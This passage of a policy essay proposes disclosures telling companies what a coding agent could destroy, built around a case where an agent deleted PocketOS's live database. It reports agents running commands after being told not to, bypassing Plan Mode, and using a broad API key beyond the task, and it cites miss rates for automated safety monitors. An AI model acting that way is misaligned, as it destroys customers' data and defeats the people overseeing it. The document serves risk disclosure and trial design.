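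Hsu and colleagues propose a related tool, the Profile Builder, which compares a company's intended controls with its actual settings. It would flag a conflict if, for example, company policy allowed an agent only to read data but the agent's credential also let it write. The Builder also records whether each entry comes from a measurement, a setting, a document or a named person's statement. An administrator should give more weight to "the scan found no other keys" than to "the owner believes there are no other keys".

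The Builder works from material that the company submits, so it could miss a key that everyone has forgotten. A search of the machine at setup is more likely to find it. The software should repeat that search whenever the agent starts, because an engineer could paste a new key into a file after setup.

### A disclosure for a company like PocketOS

The page below is an illustration, and no vendor has published it. It describes a company in PocketOS's position just before the loss, using facts that became public later. The file name is invented, and the brackets mark a number that only the vendor could supply.

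**ILLUSTRATION: What this coding agent could destroy in your systems**

| Item | What the administrator would see | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Keys within reach | One Railway key, in domains.env. It works across your whole account. | Scan |
| **What the agent could delete** | **Your live customer database, even during a task in staging.** | **Railway, matched to the key by the scan** |
| Can you get it back? | Deleted in the dashboard: yes, for 48 hours. Deleted by the agent through the API: no. Railway's volume backups would go too. Your newest separate backup is three months old. | Railway and scan |
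| Limits | Enforced: none on this key. Instruction only: "Never run destructive git commands unless the user asks." | Vendor |
| Known failure | In December 2025, an agent ran commands after a user told it not to run anything. Affected sessions: [number] of [number]. | Vendor |
| Residual risk | The model failed 8.2 percent of the time in its maker's test of destructive actions on production systems. The rate for your setup is unknown. | Model maker |
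| Changes | We will email you before any update that lets the agent do more without asking. | Vendor |
| **What to do now** | **Block this key. Make a separate backup and test it.** | |

The bold line about the live database would most likely have led PocketOS to choose a different setup. It connects a file on PocketOS's machine to the loss of the company's most important data, and Crane says the company would never have stored the token if it had known. Neither Cursor nor Railway alone had enough information to write that line.

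PocketOS would have learned from the line about recovery that its only separate backup was three months old, and could then have stored a newer copy elsewhere. That would have reduced the damage even if the agent had still found the key.

Disclosing the model's test result would probably have made less difference. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the failure rate at 8.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind PocketOS's agent, compared with 25.0 percent for the older Opus 4.5 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview. A buyer could use these figures to compare models. But Crane stressed that PocketOS had deliberately paid for the best model available, and a fall from 25.0 to 8.2 percent might have reassured the company without leading anyone to look for the key.

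The entry on known failures comes from Crane, who writes that a member of Cursor's team acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement". Plan Mode was supposed to stop the agent from changing anything until the user approved a plan. An administrator who knew about the bug would have had good reason not to rely on the mode to protect a live database.

The page recommends blocking the key because the alternatives are less certain. According to Railway's *Public API*, a project token works in only one environment, but PocketOS presumably needed its token for live domains. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's own server for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk. Crane had warned customers against that server because he believed it had the same permission weaknesses. An agent vendor shouldn't recommend it as safer without checking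 who is right.

### Telling customers when a default changes

A disclosure made at setup can become wrong when the vendor changes the product. For example, Anthropic gave a week's notice before it made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. Users who hadn't chosen a permission setting would get an in-product notice, and those who had chosen something other than auto mode might get a single prompt asking whether to switch. The setting would not change where a Team administrator had already fixed it. Anthropic left auto mode off by default for Enterprise customers at first, and promised to notify their administrators before changing that.

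This is a good model because it gave customers a date, a reason for the change, test results and instructions for keeping the old setting. But on Team plans, the notice Anthropic described goes to the user, and the administrator may be the only person who knows which systems the agent can reach. Administrators on every business plan should get the notice first.

The disclosure needs a separate warning about old permission rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one allowing all Python commands, but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. An engineer might return to manual approval for a delicate task because it seems more cautious, which would let the agent run any Python script without asking. When the user switches modes, the vendor could display "Your saved rule lets the agent run any Python script without your approval."

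Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a change that made customers safer. In a few sentences, it described the new 48-hour delay for API deletions and the incident that prompted it. Customers also need to know what hasn't changed. A broad token issued before the change can presumably still delete a volume, so the volume's owner has to notice the deletion within 48 hours to undo it.

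If an update lets an agent do more without asking, the vendor should give administrators enough notice to refuse it before it takes effect. If an update only adds protection, the vendor can introduce it immediately and explain it afterwards, unless customers' automated work depends on the old behaviour.

### Security, age, length and precision

A list of exposed keys and weak backups would be useful to an attacker. Vendors can avoid much of this risk by publishing only facts about their products and keeping each customer's scan results on the customer's own machine. The results should never include the keys themselves. The software should also store the results where the agent can't read them, because an agent looking for a way around an obstacle could use them to find a key. Vendors can describe a weak limit on an agent without explaining how to defeat it. For example, Anthropic reported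 how often its automated check missed attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, without publishing the attacks.

Disclosures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI added six entries to the change log of its GPT-6 Astra card within 26 days of publishing it. One entry corrected results from a health test that the company had configured wrongly. Frequent corrections are a reason to date and version every figure, as OpenAI did, rather than withhold it. Hsu and colleagues go further in their example for a coding agent, where a Profile expires after a month even if nothing has changed. Facts about a customer's keys are easier to keep current than failure rates because software can repeat the scan, while a new failure rate requires new tests.

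Length is a more serious problem, since a company might have hundreds of keys on its machines and an administrator doesn't need seven items about each one. The screen could show only the keys that can permanently destroy live data, with a link to the rest. But the software might wrongly class a dangerous key as harmless and hide it behind the link, so keys with unknown permissions should stay on the main screen until someone checks them.

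Precise percentages can also give customers too much confidence, because the rate depends so much on the test. Anthropic has published at least four miss rates for the automated check in auto mode:

| What Anthropic tested | Share that the check missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real overreaching actions by agents | 17% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic improved the check | 7% |
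| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |

Anthropic warns against treating the 7 percent as the rate in real use. OpenAI added a similar caution to its card in September, saying that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. A vendor should publish the count and describe the test next to each percentage, and list the rate for a customer's own setup as "unknown" until someone has measured it.

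### A randomised trial at setup

Whether such a disclosure would work is an open question. A vendor could test it on companies setting up a coding agent for the first time. The trial should assign whole companies to groups, because engineers at the same company share keys and talk to each other.

Both groups would get a setup screen with the same layout and the same button for blocking keys. One group would see a general caution: "The agent may make mistakes. Check what it can access before you start." The other would see the specific disclosure, including the name of each dangerous key and what the agent could delete with it. Both groups need the same button because Google's redesigned browser warning changed behaviour mainly when the new text came with a new design. If only one group had the button, researchers couldn't tell whether the information had made any difference.

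The main outcome would be whether, one day after setup, the agent could still reach a credential that can delete or overwrite production data. Software with the agent's privileges would check this the same way for both groups. It would have to search everywhere the agent could look, or merely moving the key to another folder would count as a success. Companies that skipped the screen or abandoned the setup should stay in their assigned groups, because a disclosure that drives people away has a drawback too.

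There would be three secondary outcomes:

- **Backup separation.** Does the company have a recent backup that the agent can't delete using any key within its reach?
- **Comprehension.** Can the administrator identify what the agent could delete and how long the company would have to recover it? Researchers should ask after measuring the main outcome, because the questions could prompt people to check their keys.
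- **Task completion.** Does the agent still finish the company's work over the next month? Blocking a key may stop a legitimate task, and administrators may then unblock it.

This design has an ethical problem because the researchers' software would find live keys in the control group's files, and the researchers would have to wait a day before telling anyone. They could keep the wait short and warn everyone as soon as it ended. Or they could ask engineers to set up an agent for an invented company with planted keys. That would put nobody's data at risk, but the engineers may be less careful with a database that isn't theirs.

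To calculate the sample size, suppose that 40 percent of companies still have a production credential within the agent's reach after the general caution, and that the specific disclosure would lower this to 30 percent. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when none exists (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of companies needed in each group is then:

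n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 356

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power, and 0.35 is the average of the two rates. The trial would need 712 companies in total, a modest number for a large vendor.

Researchers could enroll fewer companies if they included only those that a scan had found to have an exposed key. If half of all companies have one, the same effect would be a fall from 80 to 60 percent among those enrolled, and each group would need only 82 companies. The vendor would have to scan about 328 companies to find them.

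A third group could see the specific disclosure with the key already blocked, so the administrator would have to unblock it to give the agent access. That would show how much a safe default adds to the effect of the disclosure. With two comparisons instead of one, researchers would need a stricter significance level (2.5 percent for each) and about 432 companies per group in the original design.

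Hsu and colleagues plan to have institutions compile Profiles for real deployments, test the agents and observe the effect on decisions. They would count it as a success if the tests revealed something the institutions didn't expect, such as permissions broader than the company's policy. Their plan doesn't mention random assignment, which could show whether a Profile leads companies to remove those permissions or only to document them.

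### Why the trial can't simply count deletions

Destructive incidents are probably too rare to be the main outcome, even though customers care about lost data and not about keys as such. If 1 in 500 companies loses data each year, as in the earlier example of the confirmation and the warning, researchers could expect fewer than one loss a year in a group of 356.

If the disclosure reduced losses by a quarter, the same proportion as the fall from 40 to 30 percent, the annual rate would drop from 0.20 to 0.15 percent. To detect that with the same significance level and power, a trial would need to follow about 110,000 companies in each group for a year, roughly 300 times as many as the credentials trial. A trial's power depends on how many companies have the outcome. In the credentials trial, about 142 companies in one group and 107 in the other would have it. The trial of losses would need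 comparable numbers (about 220 and 165), but losses are so rare that almost all the companies it followed would have none.

Differences in reporting could also distort the result. Companies that had read a specific warning might be quicker to recognise a deletion as the agent's work and report it, which would make the disclosure look less effective than it was. The vendor would need to use its own records as well as complaints to identify losses in both groups.

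The smaller trial also has a weakness, because most exposed keys will never lead to a loss. If administrators removed only the keys that agents were least likely to use, the main outcome would improve without much reduction in harm. A vendor with enough business customers could check for this by releasing the disclosure in stages and choosing at random which companies got it first. Anthropic introduced auto mode plan by plan, so comparing early and late customers would also reflect differences between individuals, small teams and large companies. With random assignment, the vendor could compare losses between companies with and without the disclosure until everyone had it, and combine results from several such releases until it had enough incidents to measure.
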